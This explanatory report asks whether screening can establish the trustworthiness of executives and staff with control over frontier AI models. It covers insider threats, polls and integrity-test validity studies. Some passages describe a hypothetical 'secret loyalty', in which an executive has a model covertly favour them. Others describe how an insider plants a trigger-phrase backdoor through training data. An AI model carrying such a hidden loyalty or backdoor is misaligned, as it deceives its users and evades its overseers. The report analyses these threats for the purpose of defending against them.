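# Can trustworthiness be assessed in people given control over frontier AI?

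## Who holds control over frontier AI, and what an assessment would have to predict

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Inside each company, a few executives decide how to build and use the models, and a larger group of employees can access the files and computing systems behind them. The most valuable files contain the weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without its maker's permission and train away its safeguards.

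Trustworthiness means the disposition to tell the truth, keep commitments and not abuse entrusted power, even when nobody is watching. Employers, governments and financial regulators have tried for decades to assess it with questionnaires, interviews, references and checks of criminal and financial records. Whether these methods would help with the people who control frontier AI depends on what those people can do, and on whether existing research shows that the methods predict such conduct.

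### Executives and insiders

An executive is a person with authority to decide what an AI company builds or releases, or how it uses its models. Executives can order a release against the advice of their safety staff, tell engineers to train a model towards different aims, or override a safety process to meet a deadline.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a less visible abuse that they call a secret loyalty. A chief executive or chief technology officer arranges for a model to favour that person's interests while it appears to serve its users normally. Such a model could run influence campaigns for the executive to shape public debate and government policy. Banerjee and Aarne think the ordinary constraints on insiders are weaker here, because senior leaders can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal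 review. Their scenario is hypothetical, and the precedents they cite, Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen, come from other industries. Volkswagen is the closest in form, because it sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

An insider is an employee or contractor whose access would let them steal, alter or misuse a frontier model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible harm into sabotage of the company's own research and training, catastrophic misuse of a model (such as for a bioweapon or a large cyberattack), and unauthorised copying of the weights. Staff also tend to have better tools than the public, since they may work with a new model for weeks or months before its release, sometimes in a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety filters. Anthropic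 used Mythos Preview internally from late February 2026, six weeks before announcing it.

An insider may need little data to alter a model. After the first, broad stage of training, companies shape a model's behaviour with further data, most of it private. An insider who can edit this data can plant a backdoor by adding examples that pair a chosen phrase with harmful behaviour, so that the model misbehaves only when the phrase appears. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment on the first stage of training, in which Anthropic researchers needed just 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

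In the clearest real case of abuse by an insider, a US court found a former Google engineer guilty of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The stolen material covered designs for custom hardware and software for training advanced models, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on AI security. Evidence of tampering is weaker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden flaws in AI models, cites a Chinese press report that an intern sabotaged a model's training by changing code, but notes that information on the incident is limited.

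In a more recent case, which is still before the courts, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026. The engineer, who had joined the company in July 2025, is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the engineer hid an encrypted recorder behind the television in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). Prosecutors have since alleged that the engineer uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).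 The engineer had no authority to attend meetings in the conference room, so if the allegations are true, a list of each person's permissions would have understated what the engineer could reach.

The difference between the two groups also matters for assessment. An insider who copies weights breaks a rule, and a log or camera may record it. An executive who redirects a model may be exercising authority that comes with the job, and the people who would have to call it misconduct mostly report to that executive. But executives act in view of many colleagues, while Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers have hands-on access to training data and weights with much less visibility.

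Assessing people is also only one defence. Delaney and colleagues divide the risk into means, motive and opportunity, and place security vetting under motive. Reducing the number of people with access, which the research organisation RAND recommended in 2024, limits opportunity instead, and works whatever those people are like. This is much easier to do with insiders than with executives, because a company can remove an engineer's access but still needs someone in charge.

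### Public distrust and what it measures

In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC published a poll, conducted with the firm Generation Lab, of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. It covered nine technology leaders, and *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes its question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Most respondents distrusted each of the nine. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports distrust ranging from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir, with Sam Altman of OpenAI at 69% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 75%. Only 8% of respondents thought that AI should go unregulated, while 40% wanted the federal government to set the rules and 36% wanted an independent expert body to do so.

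Figures like these explain why people ask whether anyone checks the character of those in charge, but they are poor evidence about that character. Hardly any respondents can have dealt with any of the nine leaders, so the answers reflect news coverage, the companies' products and politics. The poll also seems to have given respondents no way to say they didn't know. In *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*, midian182 gives the share who trust eight of the nine leaders. For each of the eight, the trusting and distrusting shares add up to about 100%, so respondents who had barely heard of a leader apparently gave a verdict anyway.

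General mood also affected the CNBC poll's results. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) describes a separate Generation Lab poll of the same age group, taken at about the same time. In that poll, 66% disapproved of the president's performance, 48% called the economy poor, and the most common answer to which party would lower the cost of living was "neither". Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, summed up the respondents as "thumbs-down on everything". The CNBC poll therefore measures reputation in a year when young people were negative about much else.

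### The parts of trustworthiness

"Act responsibly" could mean almost anything, so an assessment needs a narrower target. One part of that target is honesty, which means not trying to make others believe what one thinks is false. An honest executive, for example, would tell the board about a failed safety test. Another part is keeping commitments, which tests character when it turns out to require a sacrifice, as when a company has promised to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready and a competitor then releases its own. A third is restraint with power, which means using access or authority only for the purposes for which others granted it. For example, an engineer who is able to read customers' private conversations does not read them without a work reason.

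A person can have one of these parts of trustworthiness without the others. For example, a founder may be open about wanting more control than anyone should have, and a habitual exaggerator may never touch money or data that belong to someone else. Evidence about one part is therefore not enough to judge the others. A test that predicts theft from an employer is, on its own, weak evidence of whether someone will keep a public promise. Restraint probably matters most for insiders, because their access is what would let them do harm. Executives need all three, since boards, governments and their own staff rely on what they say.

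Trustworthiness is separate from competence and good judgement. An honest engineer can expose the weights by misconfiguring a server, and an executive who weighs the evidence in good faith may still release a model too early and do great damage. Trustworthiness also has nothing to do with whether a person shares the assessor's views, although in practice it is hard to keep that agreement from affecting the assessment. People who want AI development to slow down will be inclined to see a fast-moving executive as reckless or dishonest, and people who want it to speed up may see a cautious one as a hypocrite protecting a market position.

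*Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023), an essay by Michael Watkins, a leadership professor at the business school IMD, shows how easily these are confused. It appeared just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated its chief executive. Watkins compares advanced AI to a weapon of mass destruction and proposes that its leaders face something like the psychological screening of people who control such weapons. The comparison is serious, but his reasons for doubting the chief executive include a stockpile of survival supplies. He also contrasts him with an interim successor who favoured slowing down, which is a difference of opinion about policy. The essay ends with a sample test of 40 statements, which Watkins says is only an illustration. They cover impulsiveness, suspicion, empathy, drug and alcohol use, aggression and mental illness. None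 is about lying, and the closest to a broken commitment is about neglecting responsibilities because of substance use. The warning signs include "I worry a lot about making mistakes", though many people would want that quality in someone running an AI company.

Another approach starts from the dark traits, which are narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), psychopathy and sadism as researchers measure them in the general population. *Risks from malevolent actors*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out an argument by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann that people with these traits raise the risk of catastrophe when they gain power. Better measures might allow institutions to make "non-malevolence" a condition of influence over powerful technologies. Non-malevolence overlaps with trustworthiness, most clearly in restraint with power, but a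 person with unremarkable scores may still lie under pressure, and a vain person may keep every promise.

### How researchers study prediction

To find out whether a test predicts conduct, researchers give it to a group of people, wait, and then record an outcome for each of them. The outcome is the criterion. It might be a recorded theft, a dismissal for misconduct or a supervisor's rating. The correlation between test scores and the criterion is the test's validity, which runs from 0, where the score carries no information, to 1, where it predicts the outcome perfectly. (A negative figure means that the prediction points the wrong way.)

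A correlation of 0.3 is easier to grasp with people in place of the number. Suppose that 200 employees take an integrity test, a questionnaire sold to employers to predict dishonest or harmful conduct at work. Their employer ranks them by score and splits them into a higher and a lower half. A year later it ranks them again, this time by how well they have behaved. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, a validity of 0.3 produces roughly this result:

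| | Better-behaved half | Worse-behaved half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 higher scorers | 60 | 40 |
| 100 lower scorers | 40 | 60 |

If there were no relation, every cell would hold 50 people. The test does better than a coin toss, and an employer who hires thousands of people might well benefit from it. But it is a weak basis for judging one individual, because 40 of the 100 people who did well on the test ended up in the worse half.

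Published figures are often corrected validities, which are higher than the correlations researchers observed. One correction adjusts for imperfect measurement. Suppose a test correlates 0.21 with supervisors' ratings of honesty, and the ratings are so inconsistent that two supervisors judging the same employees correlate at only 0.5. Dividing 0.21 by the square root of 0.5 gives about 0.30, an estimate of the correlation that a perfectly consistent rating would have produced. Another correction adjusts for a narrow range of people. If an employer hired only applicants with good scores, the follow-up includes no poor scorers, and the correlation among those hired usually understates the one among all applicants. Both corrections are reasonable in principle, but they rest on further estimates, so a reader should know whether a study reports observed or corrected figures.

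The base rate is the share of a group who will commit a given kind of misconduct. If 5 employees in every 1,000 will steal something valuable, the base rate is 0.5%. A false positive is a trustworthy person whom the assessment flags as untrustworthy. When the base rate is very low, even a fairly accurate assessment can flag far more trustworthy people than future offenders.

### Whom the studies followed

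Most studies of this kind followed staff in shops, banks and warehouses. They usually measured some form of counterproductive work behaviour, the research term for theft, fraud, sabotage, absence and other conduct that harms an employer. Most of what the researchers counted was petty, such as missing stock, short tills and days off without a reason. This was a reasonable choice because petty misconduct is common enough to count.

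The concern with frontier AI is rare, large and deliberate abuse by able people, and there may be too few cases to test whether an assessment predicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. If nobody in a sample commits the act, researchers can't calculate a correlation, because that requires an outcome that varies. There are also few executives to test. Suppose researchers somehow tested 50 of them, had a sound measure of the outcome, and found a correlation of 0.3. The conventional 95% confidence interval would run from 0.02 to 0.53, or from practically no relation to a strong one.

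Applying the existing evidence to AI companies therefore requires extrapolation, and how far it holds is an open question. Small and large dishonesty may share a cause, such as a habit of making excuses for oneself, in which case a test that detects pilfering would also detect some of the people capable of worse. But an able candidate can often tell what a question is meant to detect, and some may also have help. *AI Security Priorities* warns that foreign states are trying to reach AI technology by recruiting insiders and submitting deceptive applications for remote jobs, and considers the commercial background checks that most technology companies use insufficient against such threats. Studies built on recorded misconduct have a related weakness, since they count an employee who steals and hides it well as honest. A test validated on such records may therefore partly predict clumsiness,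 which is unlikely in a capable engineer working with a foreign intelligence service.

Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation for executives to be greatest after a sudden jump in what the models can do, when a chief executive might hold a kind of power that nobody has held before. An assessment at the time of appointment would have to predict an executive's conduct in that situation from their conduct in much milder ones.

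## What a modest correlation can do when serious misconduct is rare

An assessment's value depends on its validity, the base rate of misconduct, and how many people the assessor is willing to turn away. Two invented cases, one for insiders and one for executives, show how these interact. Each is worked through with validities of 0.15 and 0.40. In *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, the psychologist Paul Sackett puts the average validity of integrity tests between those values, at 0.2 to 0.3.

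Both cases assume that everyone has some underlying level of risk, and that the people with the highest risk are the ones who commit the misconduct. They also assume that risk and test score are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and the average score worsens in a straight line as risk rises, with the same scatter around the line at every level. Nobody has checked whether these assumptions hold for the worst person in a thousand. If some betrayers are ordinary people blackmailed by a foreign intelligence service, they may not stand out on any scale of character, and a test would do worse than the figures below.

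### Insiders: five betrayers among 5,000 staff

Suppose that an AI company has 5,000 staff and that 5 of them will commit a serious betrayal, such as copying the weights for a foreign state. The base rate is then 0.1%. The true rate may be higher or lower, but this order of magnitude is plausible. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's review of lie-detector screening in US government agencies, estimates that major threats almost certainly make up far less than 1% of staff in national security agencies.

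The company tests everyone and refuses access to the 250 people (5%) with the worst scores. Under the assumption above, the five betrayers are the top 0.1% on risk, and people in that group average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation is a unit of spread. About two-thirds of people lie within one of the mean.) Multiplying that distance by the test's validity gives how much worse the average betrayer scores than the average employee. At a validity of 0.15, the difference is 0.15 × 3.37, or about 0.5 standard deviations. The cut-off for refusal is 1.64 standard deviations worse than average, and about 12% of betrayers score beyond it. At a validity of 0.40, the average betrayer scores about 1.35 standard deviations worse than the average employee, and about 37% of betrayers fall beyond the cut-off.

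| | Validity 0.15 | Validity 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayers refused access, of 5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Harmless people refused access | 249 | 248 |
| Harmless people refused per betrayer refused | about 400 | about 130 |
| Risk among those who keep access | 0.092% | 0.066% |

The company could refuse more betrayers with a stricter cut-off. To refuse half of them, it would have to refuse about 450 people at a validity of 0.40, and about 1,500 at 0.15.

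The National Research Council found that the base rate matters more than either the accuracy of the test or the choice of cut-off. There are about 1,000 times as many false positives per correct detection when 1 person in 1,000 is guilty as when half are. *Detecting Infrequent Deception* (1987) used equations to reach a similar result. To find rare deception, a test would need to be far more accurate than even its strongest supporters claim. If 1 person in 1,000 is a betrayer, a test that caught every betrayer would still have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless people for a flag to be more likely right than wrong.

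### The base rate as a rival to the test

In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that an efficient test must produce more correct decisions than a person could make from the base rate alone, a standard that many tests fail. In the insider case, a company that gives everyone access makes 5 mistakes in 5,000 decisions. With the test at 0.40, it makes about 251, because it wrongly refuses 248 people and still admits 3 betrayers. Meehl and Rosen also complained that reports on psychological tests almost never gave base rates, so readers could not make this comparison.

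*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* describes a related confusion among psychologists, who tended to treat the share of a group who show a warning sign as if it were the share of people with the sign who belong to the group. At a validity of 0.40, 37% of betrayers fail the test, but only about 0.7% of the people who fail are betrayers. A manager who mistakes the first figure for the second will treat 248 harmless colleagues as probable betrayers.

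Counts from real employers show the same pattern. *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, describes a retailer that gave an integrity test to 3,790 people and hired them whatever their score. Of these, 2,220 failed the test. The retailer later dismissed 91 people for dishonesty, 75 of whom had failed. It caught 3.4% of those who failed, compared with 1.0% of those who passed. Judged by these records, the test was wrong 2,161 times, while a forecast that nobody would steal would have been wrong 91 times. Both counts are uncertain because some employees may have stolen without being caught.

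The study also shows why a published correlation can be hard to interpret. The correlation between failing the test and being caught is only 0.08, because both are yes-or-no facts and one is rare. If risk and score are jointly normal, the same counts imply a correlation of about 0.3 between the score and the underlying risk. The validities in the two worked cases are also correlations between score and underlying risk.

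### Executives: ten abusers among 100 candidates

The base rate may be much higher for executives, because they have more opportunity and the relevant misconduct includes more than theft. Suppose that 10% of candidates would abuse their power (a guess), and that a board rejects the worst-scoring fifth.

Of 100 candidates, 10 are now would-be abusers, and the board rejects the 20 with the highest risk scores. The would-be abusers average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on actual risk, and the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean score. At a validity of 0.15, about 28% of would-be abusers score above the cut-off, so the board rejects 2.8 of them and passes 7.2. The risk among the 80 who pass is about 9%, down from 10% among all candidates. At a validity of 0.40, the board rejects 4.4 would-be abusers, and the risk among those who pass falls to about 7%.

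A weak test helps the board more when it can select a smaller share of the candidates. *The relationship of validity coefficients to the practical effectiveness of tests in selection* (Taylor and Russell, 1939) provides tables for estimating what share of the people hired using a test will turn out well. The estimate depends on the test's validity, the share of applicants hired, and the share who would turn out well if hired without the test. If the board considered only the best-scoring tenth of candidates, the risk would fall from 10% to about 6% at a validity of 0.15, and to under 2% at 0.40.

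That is a large improvement for a modest correlation, but it leaves the board little room to select for anything else. The board would have cut ten candidates to one before considering whether that person could run the company. Sackett calls the opportunity to be selective a scarce resource, and gives the example of a supermarket with two applicants for each cashier's job. It can pick the faster one, the friendlier one or the one less likely to steal, but these may not be the same person.

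### The case for a weak test

Some critics think false positives are reason enough to reject integrity tests. *"Integrity testing" for personnel selection* (1993), an article in a business ethics journal, argues that even on charitable assumptions, the tests label so many honest people as potential thieves that they have little merit.

But counting mistakes gives a harmless engineer's loss of access the same weight as the theft of a model. *Misconceptions in Martin and Terris's (1991) "Predicting Infrequent Behavior"* (1993) makes the better argument that the acceptable number of false positives depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome. A company should refuse access when the chance of betrayal, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the harm of refusing someone harmless. In the insider case, the test at 0.15 breaks even when one betrayal does as much harm as 400 wrong refusals.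 If each wrong refusal costs $100,000 in delay and extra recruitment, the test pays for itself once a betrayal would cost more than about $40 million. At 0.40 the figure is about $13 million. The theft of a frontier model could plausibly cost more than either amount, even before anyone misused it.

Wrongly refusing an engineer access to the weights does little harm when a colleague can take over the tasks that need it, and the engineer may still have plenty of other work. The National Research Council similarly expects a false positive to do much less harm before hiring than after it, because an established employee has skills that the employer would have to rebuild. It makes an exception for very specialised applicants, and many AI researchers are that specialised.

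The number of people given access also matters. If one betrayal is enough to cause a catastrophe, a test does little for a company with five betrayers, since even with a correlation of 0.40 the chance of stopping all five is below 1%. If the company instead gives access to only 100 people, drawn from a population with the same base rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one of them is a betrayer is 9.5% without a test, 8.8% with a test at 0.15 and 6.4% with one at 0.40. The company would turn away only about five people to fill the 100 places. A weak test therefore makes more sense as an addition to tight limits on access than as a replacement for them.

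This calculation can easily leave out two harms, the rejection of honest people and complacency about those who pass. OTA pointed out that a test which gives consistent scores will repeatedly reject the same honest people, whereas interviewers and referees make different mistakes about them. Few companies train frontier models, so if all of them used the same test, a bad score could end a career in the field. The National Research Council warned that officials tend to regard people who pass a screening test as cleared, and may then relax other precautions. In the insider case, passing a test with a correlation of 0.15 lowers a person's estimated risk only from 0.100% to 0.092%, which would not justify relaxing any of those precautions.

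### Combining several measures

An obvious response to a weak test is to use several. If there are *k* measures, each with validity *r*, and every pair of them correlates at *c*, the validity of their average is:

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*))

When the measures are unrelated to one another, *c* is 0 and the validity grows with the square root of their number. Seven unrelated measures with a validity of 0.15 each would together reach about 0.40, matching the strong test in the examples above, though each alone is only as valid as the weak one. But if each pair correlates at 0.3, the seven reach only 0.24, and adding more measures can't raise the combined validity above 0.27, because each new measure mostly repeats the information and errors in the others.

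Assessments of character are likely to overlap in this way. A charming candidate will do well in an interview and will also have charmed their referees. Two referees from the same company may have formed their opinions partly by talking to each other. A search of court records depends much less on charm, so it may add more to an interview than a second interview would, even if it is less valid on its own.

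The assessor must also decide what to do when measures disagree. The National Research Council describes two rules borrowed from medicine. A parallel rule refuses anyone who fails any of the tests, and a serial rule refuses only those who fail all of them. Suppose the company in the insider case has two tests, each with a validity of 0.40, and their errors are unrelated. The parallel rule catches about 3 of the 5 betrayers and refuses about 485 harmless people. The serial rule catches an average of only 0.7 betrayers but refuses about 12 harmless people. A company that can't spare many engineers might prefer the serial rule. It could give everyone a cheap test and carefully investigate the few who fail, though most betrayers would pass the test and never be investigated. Under either rule, combining tests helps less if they tend to be wrong about the same people.

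### Founders and sitting executives

All these gains come from choosing one person over another, which, as Sackett notes, requires more applicants than openings. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei helped found the companies they lead, and founders don't normally compete with other candidates for the job. For them, a test could inform only a decision to keep or remove them.

The test would contribute little to a decision about a sitting chief executive. If the executive scored in the worst fifth, the chance that they would abuse power would rise from 10% to about 14% at a validity of 0.15, or 22% at 0.40. Few boards would remove a successful founder on such evidence. Even at the higher validity, those that did would usually be removing someone who would not have abused power, though the harm they feared might be great enough to justify the removal.

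### Candidates who know the test

An integrity test's validity also depends on whether candidates fake their answers. Sackett reports that people's scores improve substantially when researchers tell them to fake a good result. Tests nonetheless keep some validity among real job applicants, so not all applicants can be faking. Some newer tests are disguised as reasoning problems, which protects against faking until the candidate works out what they measure. One question is why American cars have become more reliable, and one possible answer is that carmakers used to build bad cars on purpose to sell spare parts. A candidate who finds this answer convincing may be inclined to excuse bad conduct.

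The National Research Council noted that the incentive to beat a polygraph test grows with the harm an undetected person could do. A shop assistant has little reason to study for an integrity test, but a candidate to run an AI company can pay for coaching, and a foreign intelligence service can prepare an engineer. If all five betrayers in the insider case learned to answer as other employees do, the cut-off would catch 5% of them on average, the same as selecting employees at random.

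Hidden misconduct is an even greater problem for researchers if the people who conceal it best also score well on the test. OTA explained that the recorded correlation could then be lower than the real one, higher or the same.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

Some people might behave well for years because they want power, and abuse it only once nobody can take it away. A clean record is evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that an untrustworthy person would probably have spoiled it by now, so it can't distinguish these people from trustworthy ones.

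A good record can lower the estimated risk only so far. In the executive case, 10 of 100 candidates would abuse power. Suppose that two-thirds of those 10 are impulsive and will eventually do something that shows it, while one-third are patient. After enough years, every impulsive abuser has been exposed, and the risk among candidates with clean records has fallen from 10% to about 3.6%. Watching for longer won't reduce it further, because the remaining candidates all behave the same way until the patient abusers get the chance they are waiting for. Adding other measures doesn't help much either. A patient abuser also gives good answers in the interview, treats future referees well and stays out of court, so interviews, references and court records are all wrong about the same person.

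Few people can be perfectly patient, though. Pretending to be trustworthy can mean giving up smaller gains for years, in front of colleagues who may be rivals, and one lapse can expose the pretence. An engineer placed in a company by a foreign intelligence service might have to pretend for only a few months before reaching the weights, while a future chief executive might have to do so for a decade or more. Long observation should therefore reveal more about executives than about recent recruits, although executives also have far more to gain from waiting. Some people who end up abusing power will not have planned to, so even their honest answers on a test would have given no warning.

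## Validation studies of integrity tests

The worked cases used a weak test with a validity of 0.15 and a strong one with a validity of 0.40. Researchers who have pooled studies of real integrity tests disagree about which figure is closer to the truth, and the answer depends heavily on what the scores are compared with. Scores agree fairly well with what people admit about themselves, but much less well with what employers and colleagues report.

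### What the tests ask

Overt integrity tests, which Sackett traces to the polygraph industry of the 1960s and 1970s, consist of direct questions about dishonesty. The questions cover the applicant's views on how common and how easy theft is, how harshly employers should punish it, and what might excuse it, as well as how often the applicant has thought about stealing. Applicants might have to estimate what share of employees take things from work, or say whether a long-serving cashier should lose the job over a missing five dollars. Some tests also include questions about past misconduct, such as the value of goods the applicant has taken from past employers.

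The scoring assumes that people who steal tend to see theft as common, easy and forgivable, partly because this view excuses their own conduct. Each tolerant answer or admission counts against the applicant, and the employer compares the total with a cut-off. But honest people can hold the same beliefs for other reasons. An AI company pays its security engineers to notice how easily a colleague could copy the weights, so their truthful answers about the ease of theft would count against them. The company could rewrite the questions, but it wouldn't know how valid the new version was.

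Personality-based tests disguise their purpose. One of them, the Employment Inventory, covers trouble with authority, thrill-seeking, hostility, an unhappy home life and lack of motivation at work. An item might ask whether the applicant enjoys taking risks, or whether most of their supervisors have been unfair. Answers that suggest dependability and self-control improve the score. Publishers say their tests measure many qualities, from moral reasoning to proneness to violence. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt suspected that most of the tests measure one broad trait, conscientiousness (*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, 1992).

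Sackett adds that integrity tests give more weight to self-control than general conscientiousness questionnaires do. This should help them identify impulsive people, but it is a drawback if the main worry is an executive who behaves well for years while waiting for power, because such a person has more self-control than most.

Sackett also distinguishes misconduct that a person starts for gain or excitement from misconduct that reacts to something the employer did, such as a perceived injustice. Personality affects the second kind too, since people differ in how readily they perceive unfairness and retaliate. But the provocation comes after hiring, and a hiring test can't predict that an engineer will lose a promotion or come to believe that the company has betrayed its mission.

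### The first large meta-analysis

Ones and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies to estimate an average. They contacted the publishers of all 43 integrity tests that an earlier review had found in use in the United States, as well as the publishers of some tests the review had missed. They collected 665 validity figures across 576,464 data points. (The journal version, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), gives 576,460.) Of the 665 figures, 222 concerned job performance and 443 counterproductive behaviour. About three-quarters came from service industries, especially retail.

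The best-known result is a corrected validity of 0.41 for supervisors' ratings of job performance. It comes from predictive studies of job applicants, in which researchers test people first and record the criterion later. (In a concurrent study, they collect both at about the same time, usually from current staff.) The result is based on 23 of the 665 figures, covering 6,674 people. The average across all 222 figures on job performance was 0.34.

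Corrections account for a good part of these numbers. Across all the predictive studies that used supervisors' ratings, the average observed correlation was 0.19. Ones and colleagues took the reliability of such ratings to be 0.52, and dividing 0.19 by the square root of 0.52 gives 0.26. They then adjusted for the narrower range of scores among people already hired, which raised the estimate to 0.32.

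The average corrected validity for misconduct was 0.47, but results varied greatly between studies. The average was 0.58 when misconduct was measured by people's own admissions, and 0.32 when it was measured externally, such as through records or supervisors' reports. The studies that best match an employer's situation tested job applicants and later measured their misconduct externally. In those studies, validity for a broad range of misconduct was 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based tests.

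In such studies, overt tests had a validity of only 0.13 for predicting theft alone. Ones and colleagues thought this might be too low, because they had no estimate of how reliable records of theft are. But even if that reliability were only 0.30, correcting for it would raise the validity only to 0.20. The validity for theft is probably the most relevant to an insider who might copy the weights, because the broad criterion includes lateness, absence and disciplinary trouble, which a spy may not show.

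Some of the other averages are hard to believe. For overt tests given to current employees, the corrected correlation with admissions of broad misconduct was 0.99, which would mean that a questionnaire could rank people by misconduct almost perfectly. More likely, the questionnaire and the admissions measured much the same thing, or the corrections were too large. The correlation with external measures was 0.94 when they were collected at the same time as the test, but 0.09 when researchers recorded employees' later misconduct. Ones and colleagues had no ready explanation for the 0.09, and they warned that concurrent studies may overstate what a test can predict.

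### A smaller pool and lower estimates

Two decades later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, repeated the analysis with stricter rules, including only studies that met professional standards for validating a test and measured individuals' behaviour at work. This left 104 studies with 134 separate samples. Their corrected estimates were lower throughout than the earlier ones.

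| Criterion | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Misconduct, all measures | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct, self-reported | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct, other sources | 0.32 | 0.11 (reports by others), 0.15 (employee records) |

The two columns use different corrections. In their main estimates, Van Iddekinge and colleagues adjusted only for unreliable measurement of the outcomes. They had little data on how much narrower the range of scores is among people already hired, but when they tried correcting for it, the estimate for job performance rose only from 0.15 to 0.18.

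They also compared test publishers' studies with those by others. For job performance, the publishers' studies gave 0.27 and the others 0.12. Publishers have an interest in high figures, and most of the evidence on integrity tests has come from them or depended on their cooperation. Ones and colleagues had found that published and unpublished results barely differed, but that doesn't settle whether publishers' results are inflated, because a publisher's study can appear in a journal too.

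### The dispute over the two estimates

The journal printed replies alongside the new analysis, including one by representatives of the testing industry. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) welcomed the confirmation that the tests are related to misconduct and attributed the analysis's more cautious conclusions to its limited scope.

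Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012) argued in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* that the new analysis covered only part of the available results and included some scales that were not integrity tests. They also criticised how it handled range restriction and how it separated the effects of different study designs. They pointed out that a gap between publishers' studies and other studies doesn't prove bias, because publishers might more often study real applicants or have better access to good performance data.

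Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012). Of the studies from the 1993 analysis that they could obtain, only about 30% met their inclusion criteria. Some kinds of study that they excluded gave suspiciously high figures, with corrected validities of up to 0.80 in studies involving polygraphs. The two groups partly agreed on this point, since Ones and colleagues had written in 1992 that a test's agreement with polygraph results was not by itself convincing evidence that the test works in hiring.

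Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, doubted that the stricter rules explained the lower figures. If the rules did explain them, the choice between the two analyses would depend on whether the rules were sensible. They compared the analyses on the studies that matter most to employers, which are predictive, use applicants and don't rely on self-reports. They concluded that the difference was unlikely to come from the exclusions, the corrections or chance variation in which studies were available. Neither team had documented all its individual results, so nobody could trace where the two sets of figures diverged.

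An AI company choosing a test therefore has no agreed figure to plan with. It is safer to assume the lower estimates are right, because a company that overrates its test may relax its other precautions.

### Why self-reports and records disagree

In the 2012 analysis, the tests' validity for predicting misconduct was 0.42 when misconduct was measured by self-reports and 0.15 when it was measured by employee records. Both measures have flaws, which bias the estimate in opposite directions.

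Self-report studies typically ask the same people to take the test and to say how often they have stolen, skipped work or broken rules. Candour affects both sets of answers. Someone willing to admit stealing stock may also be willing to say that most people would do the same, while someone who hides the theft will probably condemn theft on the test. The correlation between test scores and reported misconduct therefore partly reflects how candid people are. An applicant who truthfully admits a small theft can fail a test that a practised liar passes, which is a problem for a measure of trustworthiness. Some overt tests make this problem worse by counting admissions in the score.

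Ones and colleagues defended self-reports by citing research on juvenile delinquents, whose admissions correlated at about 0.50 with what they had actually done. But if an integrity test were related to admissions only through actual conduct, its correlation with admissions would be its correlation with conduct multiplied by 0.50. The 0.58 that Ones and colleagues found for admissions would then require a correlation of 1.16 with conduct, and no correlation can exceed 1. The 0.50 is a rough estimate from a different population, but the result suggests that something besides conduct connects the tests to admissions.

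Employers' records count undetected thieves as honest. If the thieves who are caught are typical of all thieves, this lowers the correlation between test scores and records. Missed cases alone would reduce a true validity of 0.42 to 0.15 only if records correlated at about 0.36 with what employees actually did. A correlation that low is quite possible for theft but less so for absence, which employers routinely count. Reports by colleagues and supervisors miss cases too, because they cover only what someone saw, and they also depend on how much the observer likes the employee.

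The true validity for ordinary workplace misconduct therefore probably lies between the two figures. Neither kind of criterion would work well for the betrayals that would matter most at an AI company, because few people would admit on a questionnaire to spying, and a successful spy doesn't appear in the records.

### Revised estimates for job performance

The best-known figure, 0.41 for job performance, fell after a later argument about corrections. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give 0.31 for integrity tests in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, which sets out the practical consequences of their 2022 technical paper.

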